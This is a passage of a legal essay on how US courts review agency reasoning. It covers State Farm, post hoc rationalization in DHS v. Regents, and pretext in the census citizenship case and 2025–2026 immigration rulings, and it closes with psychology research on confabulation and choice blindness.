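*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was even more lenient. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a new railroad line in Utah after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court thought the report should have included more about the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that the central principle in such cases was deference. Courts decide what the National Environmental Policy Act means by a "detailed" report, but the agency decides which details are useful to it. The Board did not have to study separate projects in other places.

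A year earlier, in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court had been much stricter. The EPA had rejected more than 20 states' plans for controlling ozone pollution and replaced them with a single federal plan. It decided what factories and power plants must install by calculating, for the states as a group, the point at which further spending would yield diminishing returns. Commenters asked what would happen if some states dropped out. Several then did, because courts blocked the EPA from rejecting their plans.

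The EPA pointed out that it had known about the problem and had provided that the rule would still apply to the remaining states. The majority replied that "awareness is not itself an explanation" and put the rule on hold. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting for four justices, thought the EPA's method probably produced the same answer no matter how many states took part. If so, the EPA had failed to explain something unimportant while dealing with thousands of comments.

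Bolinder reconciles *Ohio* with the lenient cases by arguing that the EPA gave no explanation on the point, whereas an explanation that is merely unconvincing can pass the test. This distinction helps only partly, because the railroad report also left things out, and the Court decided that they didn't need to be there. Before judges can say that an agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, they have to decide what is important. That question decided *Ohio*, and the justices split over it 5–4.

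Agencies usually win such challenges in the Supreme Court. Bolinder cites a 2016 survey by Gersen and Vermeule, who counted 64 decisions since State Farm and found that the agency lost 13 percent. He also cites Sunstein and Miles, who reported in 2007 that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Republican appointees did the reverse. If judges find gaps mainly in explanations for policies they dislike, that is a serious argument for deferential review, but it doesn't establish which of the rejected explanations were adequate.

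### Does the test have a basis in the statute?

The APA uses the words "arbitrary" and "capricious" without defining them. In January 2026 the law professor Richard Pierce, in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, argued that justices who take the text seriously could make a good case for overruling State Farm. For most rules the statute requires little more than notice, a chance to comment and a "concise general statement," and courts have expanded these requirements into much heavier duties. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that one of these duties, to disclose the studies behind a proposed rule, had no basis in the text. Pierce thinks the same reasoning would undermine State Farm.

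Pierce also points to *Pacific States Box* (1935), which he identifies as the last Supreme Court decision to define and apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test before Congress passed the APA in 1946. The Court required no findings, explanation or evidence, and upheld the agency because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. If Congress had that test in mind, State Farm requires more of agencies than Congress intended, and the ban on reasons lawyers supply later is also in doubt.

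However, the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the case was a constitutional challenge to an Oregon regulation on berry containers, and the Court reviewed the regulation as leniently as it reviews legislation. By 1946, the Court had also decided the more recent Chenery case, in which it refused to uphold a federal order on a lawyer's reasons. A defender of Pierce's reading could reply that Chenery concerned an order in a single case, and that Congress may have expected courts to review general rules more leniently.

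Bolinder points to a federal example from 1936, when Justice Benjamin Cardozo reviewed the FCC's accounting rules for telephone companies. Cardozo asked whether the rules were "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment," and he went through the companies' objections one by one. This suggests that judges in that period were deferential but did look for actual reasons.

Pierce makes the case against State Farm but hopes the Court will keep it. He argues that presidents used to adjust their predecessors' policies and now try to reverse them. The solicitor general used to change the government's position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study found as many as 20 changes in three years. He believes the country could do well under either party's policies, but not if it lurches between them every four or eight years. Requiring reasons and evidence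 for each reversal would slow this down. He would also apply this requirement to the President, whom the APA doesn't cover and who can act directly under at least 137 statutes by one count.

A duty that slows change also protects bad policies, and Rehnquist would say that voters are entitled to the change they voted for. The practical argument is strong if businesses and families need rules that last, but it better supports amending the statute to include the State Farm test than reading the statute as if it already did.

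Bolinder would keep the test but apply it more leniently. He thinks NHTSA's reasons on belts, though weak, should have been enough, and he sums up State Farm as "right test; wrong result." In 2024, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which Bolinder had argued for the challengers in the appeals court, ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. His main worry is that judges will bring that deference back under the name of State Farm. He wants them to decide entirely for themselves what the statute allows, and only then ask, deferentially, whether the agency made a reasonable choice within those limits.

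Suppose a statute lets an agency require a "reasonable number" of scrubbers on a smokestack, and the industry normally uses five to ten. On Bolinder's account, a court must first decide for itself whether the statute permits twenty. If it does, the agency chooses between fifteen and twenty. But when the statute says "reasonable," judges will find it hard to separate whether the agency had the power to make a choice from whether it chose well, and Bolinder concedes that borderline cases are difficult.

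### Explanation and motive

When the Secretary of Transportation reopened the seatbelt rule in February 1981, he cited changed economic circumstances, particularly the car industry's difficulties. By October, NHTSA was defending the rescission mainly on the ground that people would detach their belts. The evidence about belts may have persuaded the officials, or they may have wanted to help the industry all along and used that evidence as a respectable reason. The Court did not have to find out, because the explanation had the same gaps either way. Courts sometimes set a decision aside for pretext, but that is a separate and rare inquiry.

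If NHTSA had added two careful pages on airbags and a paragraph on why occasional belt users would not change their habits, the Court could well have upheld the rescission, even if nobody who made the decision had cared about either point. A statement that the department wanted to relieve struggling manufacturers would have been harder to defend, even if true, because Congress had made safety the overriding purpose of the statute.

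## DHS v. Regents: later explanations and new decisions

After it lost the seatbelt case, the Transportation Department started again and issued a new rule. An agency that loses in court may prefer to keep its old decision and just improve the explanation. The leading case on whether an agency can do this is the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), in which about 700,000 immigrants stood to lose their protection from deportation.

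### Two memoranda

In June 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program for people without legal status who had come to the United States as children, had lived there since 2007 and had no serious criminal record. DHS agreed to put off deporting them for two years at a time, a delay the courts call forbearance. Under separate regulations, they could also apply for permission to work and became eligible for Social Security and Medicare.

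In 2014 DHS announced a similar program, DAPA, for up to 4.3 million parents of citizens and permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the program. The Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2016, which left the order in place. The Trump administration canceled DAPA in June 2017, and Texas threatened to challenge DACA as well unless DHS ended it by September 5.

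On September 4, Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised DHS to end DACA, saying it had the same legal defects as DAPA. The acting secretary of DHS ended it the next day. Duke (2017), in *Memorandum on Rescission Of Deferred Action For Childhood Arrivals (DACA)*, recounted the litigation at length but gave her reason in one sentence, writing that it was "clear" the program should end given the court rulings and Sessions's letter. People whose two-year terms would expire by March 5, 2018, could renew once more if they applied within a month. Everyone else would lose protection when their current term expired.

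Several groups sued. In *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Trump* (2018), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Duke had not adequately explained why DACA was unlawful. He vacated her decision but put his order on hold for 90 days so that DHS could issue a new rescission with a fuller explanation.

Kirstjen Nielsen, who had become secretary by then, replied in June 2018. Nielsen (2018), in *Memorandum from Secretary Kirstjen M. Nielsen*, wrote that she would "decline to disturb" Duke's decision, and she gave three reasons it was sound. She argued that DACA was unlawful, that even if it wasn't, its legality was too doubtful for DHS to continue it, and that even if it was legal, it was bad enforcement policy. On policy, she wrote that Congress should decide whether to protect such a large group, that DHS should make exceptions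 only case by case, and that it needed to send a clear message that it would enforce the immigration laws against everyone. She added that people's reliance on DACA did not outweigh these concerns.

In June 2020 the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that Duke's decision was arbitrary and capricious. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, refused to consider Nielsen's second and third reasons.

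### Explain the old decision or make a new one

According to Roberts, an agency whose grounds prove inadequate has two options when the case comes back to it. It can explain more fully the reasoning it had when it acted, but it may not add new reasons. Or it can decide the matter afresh, using whatever reasons it now has, but it must then follow the procedure the law requires for a new decision.

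The Court thought Nielsen had explained Duke's decision further instead of making a new one. She had left Duke's decision standing, and the government's lawyers then asked the trial court to leave it "in place." The Court therefore considered only the one reason Duke had given, that DACA was unlawful.

Nielsen's policy reasons were clearly new. Duke had written in the background section of her memo that deferred action was meant for individual cases and that Congress had not provided these benefits, but she presented both points as part of the legal objection to DACA. Nielsen offered similar points as reasons to end the program even if it was lawful.

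The argument about doubtful legality is a closer call. Duke relied on Sessions's letter, in which he predicted that DACA would probably lose in court. The government argued that Duke had therefore acted partly to avoid litigation. Roberts replied that she never gave this as a reason. He added that an agency that believes a program is illegal presumably has to act, but one that is merely unsure may decide to continue the program and wait for the courts to rule. Duke had not explained what she would do if the choice were hers, so the Court could not assume that she would have ended a program whose legality was uncertain.

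Nielsen could have avoided the problem by writing that she was rescinding DACA herself. Nobody outside the administration knows why she didn't. Eidelson, a law professor who was co-counsel for some of the challengers, suggests some possible motives in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021), though he acknowledges that he is speculating. A new decision might have restarted the litigation and delayed the Supreme Court review the administration wanted. It might also have required a new wind-down period, and it would have drawn fresh attention to an unpopular choice.

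### What Duke left out

The Court did not decide whether DACA was legal. The immigration statute makes the Attorney General's answers to legal questions binding on the secretary, and the challengers had not addressed whether Duke had to explain a legal conclusion that wasn't hers to make. So the Court took Sessions's conclusion as given and reviewed how Duke had responded to it.

DACA consisted of forbearance and benefits. On Roberts's reading, the Fifth Circuit had objected to DAPA because it made millions of people eligible for work permits and public benefits, and had left DHS free to decide whom to deport. Even if Sessions was right that DACA had the same defect, DHS could have dropped the benefits and kept the forbearance. Duke ended both and gave no reason for ending forbearance. Roberts compared this to NHTSA's mistake over airbags, when the agency abandoned a whole requirement because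 it had found a problem with automatic belts. The government replied that DHS could reasonably see forbearance and benefits as linked. "Perhaps," Roberts wrote, but that did not show that DHS had considered separating them.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, called this interpretation of the Fifth Circuit's opinion "highly questionable." Nielsen had also read the opinion differently, as objecting to the scale of the non-enforcement itself, which would make forbearance unlawful too. She made this point under her first reason, the one she shared with Duke, so it could fairly be considered an elaboration of Duke's reason. Roberts relied on his own reading and did not discuss hers.

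Duke had also failed to consider how people had relied on DACA, which an agency must do when it changes a long-standing policy. The challengers said that recipients had enrolled in degree programs, started businesses, bought homes and had children because they expected DACA to continue. A group of businesses estimated that replacing DACA recipients would cost employers $6.3 billion. Duke did allow some renewals, but only to make the wind-down easier to administer. The Court thought she might have considered giving people time to finish a degree, a term of military service or a course of medical treatment.

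The government answered that nobody could reasonably rely on a program that gave benefits for only two years at a time and expressly conferred no rights. Roberts agreed that this could make the reliance weaker, but said that DHS had to weigh that reliance itself and had not done so.

All the justices accepted that DHS could end DACA if it did so properly. The majority did not say whether Nielsen's reasons would have been good enough in a new decision. Those reasons would at least have addressed both gaps, because she objected to exempting a whole class of people from enforcement, which is an objection to forbearance, and she discussed reliance. The case therefore depended heavily on whether the Court could consider what she wrote.

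### Does the ban bind the head of the agency?

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting on this point, argued that the Court could consider Nielsen's memo. He read the earlier cases as limiting who may supply the reasons for a decision. Judges may not uphold a decision on grounds that lawyers or judges came up with, but Nielsen was the official Congress had put in charge. He quoted an opinion by Merrick Garland, then an appeals judge, which said that the ban "is not a time barrier" that stops an agency from explaining itself further. He also found it odd to ignore a cabinet secretary's explanation and then send the case back to her department for one.

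Kavanaugh conceded that courts may sometimes refuse to consider an official's later explanation when an agency has decided an individual case, because they are reviewing how the agency treated that person. But he saw the end of DACA as a rule with continuing effect, and thought it made no difference whether the latest official explanation was two years old or three. In any event, he considered Nielsen's memo a new agency action.

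Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker." In *Overton Park*, the Court had rejected affidavits from the agency's own officials. Roberts saw no authority for exempting rules from the ban, and the government hadn't asked for an exemption. He also cited Garland's opinion for the narrower point that an agency may expand on a conclusion it first stated too briefly.

He gave three reasons why timing matters. If an agency must make a new decision before using new reasons, the people affected and the public can respond to those reasons in time. Holding the agency to its original reasons also gives people more confidence that it isn't just saying whatever will win the lawsuit. And courts and challengers don't have to "chase a moving target." Nielsen had written nine months after Duke acted, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, three trial courts had found flaws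 in Duke's explanation.

Kavanaugh's view fits the original justification for the Chenery rule better than Roberts's does. If the point is to keep judges from making choices that belong to the agency, relying on Nielsen's memo would have done no harm, because she was entitled to make the choice. Roberts needed a different justification, and his best is probably the one about litigating positions. A secretary who writes after her department loses in court knows which gaps she has to fill, and her signature does not show that she would have reached the same decision if the department had won. But this is also true of a secretary who makes a new decision after losing, yet Roberts would let her use any reasons she likes.

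### The political price

Eidelson thinks the best defense of the ruling is political accountability. When Duke ended DACA, the White House presented the decision as legally required. The press office said the administration had only two real options, an orderly wind-down or sudden cancellation by a judge. In January 2018, Nielsen told senators that neither she nor the President had the authority to extend the deadline. Five months later, she wrote that she lacked the confidence to continue DACA "whether the courts would ultimately uphold it or not."

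Hardly anyone noticed Nielsen's memo. Eidelson found no mention of it in a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers for the week after it was issued, and a search of broadcast transcripts also found none. If the Court had accepted her reasons, the administration could have told the public that it had no choice and won in court by saying that it did have one. A new decision would have made people more likely to notice the change in reasons.

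Kavanaugh expected DHS to relabel Nielsen's memo and reissue it, so he thought the ruling would cause only "some delay." The government had also told the Court there was no reason to think its position would change. But Eidelson reports that the administration did not return to Nielsen's reasons after it lost. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS updates DACA rescission memo*, President Biden replaced the memo on January 20, 2021, with an order to preserve DACA.

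This is weak evidence that having to decide openly changes what an administration does. The administration may have been unwilling to defend the choice in public, but only seven months were left in the presidential term, with an election in between, so it may instead have run out of time.

Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that the courts had stopped the government from ending DACA for an entire presidential term without holding that it couldn't do so. Thomas predicted that agencies would grant fewer temporary reprieves if withdrawing them took years of lawsuits and paperwork.

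Nielsen could probably have made a new decision in another three-page memo, because the lower courts had uniformly rejected the claim that DHS needed public comments before ending DACA. DHS was therefore partly responsible for the delay after June 2018, because it chose to keep defending Duke's decision. But a new decision would have invited new lawsuits, and the delay was a real setback for an administration that had campaigned on ending the program.

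Eidelson's argument is also weaker because a new decision could be so short. If Nielsen could have satisfied the Court by changing a few words in a memo that no newspaper mentioned, the newspapers might have missed the new version too. Eidelson thinks a fresh rescission would have been harder to overlook, particularly if it came with a new wind-down. He also concedes that the public takes little interest in the vast majority of agency decisions. In those cases, accountability to voters is a weak justification for the ban, although Roberts's other two reasons still apply.

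### Later cases

In October 2021, DHS took the second option and made a new decision. The first Trump administration had started a program, usually called Remain in Mexico, that sent certain migrants back to Mexico to wait for their immigration hearings. DHS had enrolled 68,039 people in it by the end of 2020. Alejandro Mayorkas, the new DHS secretary, ended the program on June 1, 2021, but a trial court found his explanation inadequate and vacated the decision. On October 29, Mayorkas issued a four-page memo and a 39-page addendum. He acknowledged that border encounters had fallen significantly after the program began and called this the strongest argument for keeping it, but he concluded that the benefits did not justify the costs. He wrote that he was "hereby terminating" the program.

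The appeals court treated the October documents as more argument for the June decision and objected that DHS had never seriously reconsidered. The Supreme Court held in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that they were a new decision. Roberts again wrote for a 5–4 majority, which Kavanaugh joined. The opinion's official summary explains that the ban on post hoc rationalization applies only when an agency chooses to elaborate on its old decision, and Mayorkas had chosen to decide again. DHS could do this even while it was appealing the ruling against the June decision. The Court left the trial court to consider whether the new reasons were adequate, as The Volokh Conspiracy noted.

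Mayorkas reached the same result twice in five months, and he wrote the second explanation knowing what a judge had disliked about the first. The appeals court suspected that he had already made up his mind, and it may well have been right. The Supreme Court asked whether he had made a new decision, as he had plainly said he had, and did not require him to show that his mind was still open when he made it.

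Elaboration can also succeed, as it did in the D.C. Circuit's *Matthew McGough v. United States of America* (2026). The Navy had discharged an officer for misconduct on "other than honorable" terms. A review board found that he deserved an honorable discharge, but in January 2023 a higher Navy authority overruled the board in a short decision. The officer asked that authority to reconsider. In April it refused and issued a longer memo that described the evidence against him and explained why it outweighed the testimony in his favor.

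The appeals court considered the April memo because it explained the January decision more fully and "did not add new, independent reasons." Like Nielsen, the Navy authority said it was leaving the earlier decision alone, but unlike her, it kept to the original ground. It also wrote the memo before the officer went to court. The memo did correct a misdescription of the board's findings, but the court treated that as immaterial. The ruling is unpublished, so it carries less weight than a full opinion.

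The First Circuit's *American Hospital Association v. Kennedy* (2026) concerned a decision for which the agency initially gave almost no reasons. Since 1992, drug manufacturers have had to sell certain drugs at a discount to hospitals that serve poor and rural areas. In July 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced a trial program that would let nine manufacturers charge these hospitals full price and pay them a rebate later. Many of the hospitals had less than eleven days' cash on hand.

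The trial court found that the documents the government produced contained no explanation for the change, and it blocked the program. The government offered a declaration by the director of the office in charge, but the judge refused to rely on it because it was largely post hoc rationalization. On January 7, 2026, the appeals court declined to suspend the judge's order. The government had argued, much as Kavanaugh might have, that the declaration came from the officer with authority to act. The court replied that an agency can't elaborate on an explanation it never gave. The ruling was preliminary and decided only that the government had not made a strong showing that it was likely to win the appeal.

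### Telling elaboration from a new reason

Suppose a park superintendent signs a memo in March closing a canyon trail to bicycles. Her only reason is that cyclists are colliding with hikers on the narrow stretch below the bridge. A cycling club sues. In November she signs a second memo, in which she writes that she stands by the closure and makes four points:

- The rangers' log for the two years before the closure records fourteen collisions, eleven of them below the bridge.
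- Bicycle tires are wearing away the edge of the trail.
- Nobody has been hurt on the trail since the closure.
- A one-way system for cyclists would not work, because hikers would still be walking toward them.

She stands by the old decision and hasn't made a new one, so the court has to compare her reasons in November with her reason in March.

To tell whether a point is a new ground, we can ask whether it would still support the closure if the original reason were false. Wear on the trail would be a reason to ban bicycles even if no cyclist had ever hit a hiker, so it is a new ground and the court must ignore it. The ranger's log matters only as evidence of collisions, so the court can consider it. Nielsen's memo made the test easy to apply, because she called her reasons "independently sufficient" and introduced the second and third with "regardless of whether."

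The other two points also depend on the danger to hikers, so we must also ask whether each was part of her reasoning in March. The safety record since the closure was not, because it didn't exist yet. The one-way system is harder to judge, because the answer depends on when she first considered it. If a February note in the file shows that she considered and rejected the idea, she is explaining what she thought at the time. If she first heard of it from the club's lawyers, she is filling a gap in her reasoning, much as DHS would have been if it had first considered forbearance without benefits after the lawsuits began. The November memo might read the same either way, so the court would have to check the file.

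She can still use all four points if she issues a new closure order through the park's procedure. The court would then judge the new order on the reasons in it, including the wear on the trail.

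## When the stated reason is not the real one

A reason can be timely and adequate and still have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the park superintendent closed the canyon trail to bicycles because a county commissioner who hikes there kept pestering her. She didn't care about collisions, but she knew the rangers' log recorded many, so she cited them in her March memo. The memo passes both the Chenery rule and the State Farm test because she gave the reason when she made the decision and the evidence supports it.

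A pretext is a stated reason that the decider knows is not the real one. Courts rarely look for pretext in agency decisions, and the Supreme Court did not set one aside for pretext until 2019.

### Why courts rarely look

Courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise, which is called the presumption of regularity. In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Marshall (1971) wrote that this presumption does not protect a decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review." But a judge can probe an official's stated reasons thoroughly and still assume that they were the real ones.

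Courts also avoid questioning officials about how they reached their decisions. This practice comes from a long dispute over what firms could charge for services at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1938 the Supreme Court threw out the Secretary of Agriculture's limits on those charges because his procedure was faulty. He complained in a letter to the *New York Times*, reopened the matter, and set the charges at the same level for the same period. The firms said he was biased, and the trial court let them question him in person about how much of the record he had studied and which subordinates he had consulted.

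When the case came back in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that "the Secretary should never have been subjected to this examination." Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a decision, and Justice Frankfurter thought the agency's process deserved the same respect. He also didn't think the letter disqualified the Secretary. The law does not assume that cabinet officers are "flabby creatures," he wrote, and they may hold strong views and still decide a case fairly.

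Overton Park created an exception. If an official stated findings when he made a decision, a court may question him only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior." If he stated none, the court may call him to explain, because there may be no other way to review what he did. The Secretary who approved the highway through the park had never said why he thought there was no better route, so the trial court could ask him.

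An official who gives no reason is therefore easier to question than one who gives a false one. When a challenger suspects a false reason, the best evidence of bad faith is usually in emails and testimony that he can't get until he has shown other evidence of it.

### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, whose department includes the Census Bureau, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. No census had done that since 1950. Ross said he was acting on a request from the Department of Justice. The Justice Department said it needed citizenship figures for each census block, the small unit from which states build voting districts, to enforce the Voting Rights Act's ban on drawing districts that dilute minority votes.

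The Census Bureau advised against the question. It predicted that response rates among noncitizen households would fall by 5.1 percent, and it thought it could produce better citizenship data from other agencies' records. Ross answered that those records were missing for more than 10 percent of the population, and he decided to use both the records and the question. The Bureau would then have to estimate the citizenship of 13.8 million people, compared with about 35 million using the records alone. It was confident it could build a good model for the 35 million, but the model did not exist yet and nobody could say how accurate it would be.

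In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Ross's decision passed the State Farm test. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that Ross had made a reasonable choice and reasonably explained it. The majority reasoned that the evidence was uncertain and that Congress had given the choice to the Secretary, not the Bureau's statisticians. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the other four, thought the question would make the citizenship data worse and that Ross had not properly considered the risk of an undercount.

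He lost anyway, because the challengers had learned where his reason came from. The government filed the administrative record in June 2018. It soon added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers, who included 18 states, argued that the record must be incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The trial judge also ordered officials to testify, but the Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross himself.

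The papers and testimony showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after he took office, with no hint that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it but considered it his job to "find the best rationale." The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and then from the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. When both attempts failed, he had staff look into whether Ross could add the question without a request.

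The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers expressed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General directly. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the lawyers' request letter. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined. Breyer added that the official who wrote the letter had agreed under questioning that the citizenship question was "not necessary" for enforcing the Act.

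Roberts found nothing improper in any single step. A new secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, ask other agencies to support it and have lawyers work out a legal basis. But the evidence as a whole did not fit Ross's account of a routine request from another department. Roberts wrote that the voting-rights reason, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived." Agencies have to explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine genuine justifications, he wrote, and accepting contrived ones would defeat that purpose. Joined this time by Breyer's group, he sent the decision back to the department.

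Roberts was the only justice who accepted both halves of the ruling. He said the decision itself was not invalid, so Ross could have tried again with an honest reason. But the census forms were due at the printer within days, and the administration soon gave up on the question. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that this probably ended the pending lawsuits. Because so little time was left, we can't tell from the administration's retreat whether Ross had an honest reason that would have survived review.

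A court can find that a stated reason is false without finding the true one. The Supreme Court never learned why Ross wanted the citizenship question. The trial judge had concluded that his real reasons were unknown but unrelated to voting rights, and that the challengers had not proved discrimination.

### Mixed motives

Under Roberts's opinion, a court may not reject an agency's stated reasons just because the agency may also have had unstated ones. He pointed out that unstated considerations of politics, public relations and foreign affairs routinely influence policy. If any of them were enough to invalidate a decision, few important decisions would survive. The court can still meaningfully review the stated reason as long as it was a real one.

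Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this part, thought pretext could matter only if the stated reason "did not factor at all" into the decision. An agency could meet this standard very easily, because the stated reason need only have played some part, even if the decision would have been the same without it. If the superintendent cared even slightly about collisions, her memo would stand, although she would never have closed the trail without the commissioner's pestering.

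Thomas believed that Ross met the standard. He took the approaches to the immigration offices as a sign that the department thought citizenship data would be useful for several purposes, including voting rights. He also noted that Ross had changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau, which was unlikely if Ross had only been pretending to deliberate. He wrote that a judge who distrusted the administration could arrange the facts on a corkboard to make "an eye-catching conspiracy web."

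The change of plan is weaker evidence than Thomas claims, because it concerned how to collect the data, not why. The search for a sponsor is harder to explain away. If the staff were willing to take a request from almost any agency for almost any purpose, the purpose was probably not what interested them.

His warning about later cases is more persuasive. Opponents of a policy can nearly always allege a hidden motive, and their lawsuit can tie up officials in depositions even if it fails. Thomas gave the example of a 2015 order on broadband regulation by the Federal Communications Commission. A dissenting commissioner had said the agency issued it only because President Obama told it to. Justice Samuel Alito, who thought courts could not review the decision under the APA, added that any of roughly 1,000 trial judges might now order cabinet officers to submit to questioning.

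Looking for pretext has another problem, which neither dissenter raised. The challengers got their evidence largely because Ross's staff had discussed the search for a rationale in writing and Ross then filed a memo that revealed part of it. A more careful secretary could settle on a rationale by telephone before anyone writes anything down, so courts will catch careless officials more often than dishonest ones.

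### Two recent rulings

In 1990 Congress created Temporary Protected Status (TPS) for people in the United States whose home countries are suffering from war or disaster. The Department of Homeland Security now decides which countries qualify. In 2025 Secretary Kristi Noem decided to end TPS for about 60,000 people from Nepal, Honduras and Nicaragua. On December 31 a federal district judge in Northern California vacated her decisions.

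According to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Rebukes Trump Administration for Politically Driven TPS Terminations*, internal records showed that staff had drafted the decision memos for Honduras and Nicaragua before receiving updated information on conditions there. For Nepal, they did not wait for the State Department to update its report, reasoning that "the recommendation was to terminate so we should move forward." Staff had also tried to revise the country reports to emphasize improvements. The judge called the official justifications contrived, the same word Roberts had used in the census case.

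An early draft proves little by itself, since a busy office may prepare a memo for each possible outcome and sign the one that fits. The remark about Nepal is stronger evidence because it gives the recommendation as a reason to skip the information that was supposed to support it.

The government answered that the statute bars courts from reviewing TPS decisions at all. On February 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit put the ruling on hold during the appeal in *National TPS Alliance v. Noem*. The three judges expected the government to win, either because the trial court lacked jurisdiction or because the plaintiffs' arbitrary-and-capricious challenge would fail (Miller Mayer, *Appeals Court Allows Termination of TPS for Honduras, Nepal, Nicaragua*, 2026). They said they were "not writing on a blank slate," since the Supreme Court had already granted stays in similar disputes. The government repeated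 that phrase in its application to the Supreme Court in *Doe v. Noem* (2026).

On June 25 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government in a case about TPS for people from Haiti and Syria. Associated Press' *The Supreme Court lets the Trump administration end legal protections for Haitians* (2026) reports that Alito wrote that the Secretary's decisions on TPS "are not subject to judicial review." The challengers had argued that the bar on review covered only the substance of a decision, not how officials reached it. Alito found no support for that in the statute, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court greenlights Trump termination of TPS for 350,000 Haitians, Syrians*. His reasoning seems to defeat the California ruling too, whatever the memos show about when DHS decided.

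The justices still discussed motive, because the bar does not cover constitutional claims. The challengers said racial hostility motivated the decision on Haiti. The majority found President Trump's statements about Haitians insufficient to prove it, while Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the evidence was "plain to see."

The other ruling concerns arrests at immigration courthouses, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stepped up in 2025. Asylum-seekers who had come for their hearings sued in San Francisco. For more than six months, government lawyers told Judge Casey Pitts that ICE's 2025 policies reflected a deliberate and reasoned choice to make more arrests at these courthouses. Law360 reports that they then admitted the policies did not cover immigration courthouses. ICE had withdrawn its 2021 limits on such arrests without replacing them.

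In June 2026 Pitts found that the policies suffered "not from merely unreasoned decisionmaking but a complete lack of decisionmaking." He vacated them, along with a related change by the Executive Office for Immigration Review, and restored the earlier limits. The New Indian Express reports that his order applies nationwide and that he faulted officials for ignoring the danger that people would stop coming to their hearings. James Percival, the general counsel of DHS, called the ruling "naked judicial activism" and argued that officers should be able to take someone into custody when an immigration judge orders their removal, just as they do when a judge sentences a criminal defendant. That may be a good reason for some of the arrests, but a lawyer gave it after losing the case, and it doesn't cover people whose cases are still open.

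Judges have expressed this kind of distrust repeatedly since January 2025. Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026) compile the cases and the conduct that led to them in *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*, which they were still updating in October 2026. Such cases show that judges will withdraw the presumption when they think an administration has misled them. The cases can't establish how common false reasons are, because judges see only challenged decisions, and usually only the documents that the agency hands over.

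### Pretext and confabulation

Ross's staff knew they were looking for a rationale. People can also give a false account of their reasons and believe it, which psychologists call confabulation. The superintendent might sincerely think she closed the trail because of the collisions, when in fact the commissioner's calls had worn her down and she would have left it open otherwise. She would write the same memo, but no email would reveal the real reason, and she would pass a lie detector test.

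The law is badly equipped for this. The Overton Park exception requires bad faith or improper behavior, and a sincere official has shown neither. Questioning her under oath would only produce the same mistaken account again. (There are also officials who borrow their reasons, as when ChatGPT wrote the grounds for canceling humanities grants in 2025.)

Psychologists detect confabulation by controlling what people respond to and then asking them to explain their responses. Researchers now test AI models' explanations of themselves in much the same way. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a classic study in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet no one mentioned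 position as a reason. When asked whether position might have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon," which made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. Across several such pairs, learning the words roughly doubled how often students gave the associated answer, from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

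Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this position work out, as an onlooker would, what would sensibly lead someone to prefer a pair of stockings, and report that rather than a memory of what caused their choice. If so, confabulated reasons will tend to be good, and a test of whether a reason is adequate will not detect them.

Newell and Shanks (2014) object that the stockings' position may have affected choices indirectly. A shopper who looks from left to right and finds no difference might settle on the last pair because it seems slightly finer at that moment. Her reason would then be an honest report of the final step in her decision. This is a fair criticism of the claim that people have no insight into their choices. But anyone who took her reason at face value would still be wrong about what would have changed her choice, since rearranging the stockings would have changed it.

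Choice-blindness experiments avoid that problem because the person explains a choice he didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the person to explain the choice. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

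Participants immediately noticed the switch in only 13 percent of the switched trials. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. People explained why they had "chosen" the faces they had rejected about as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

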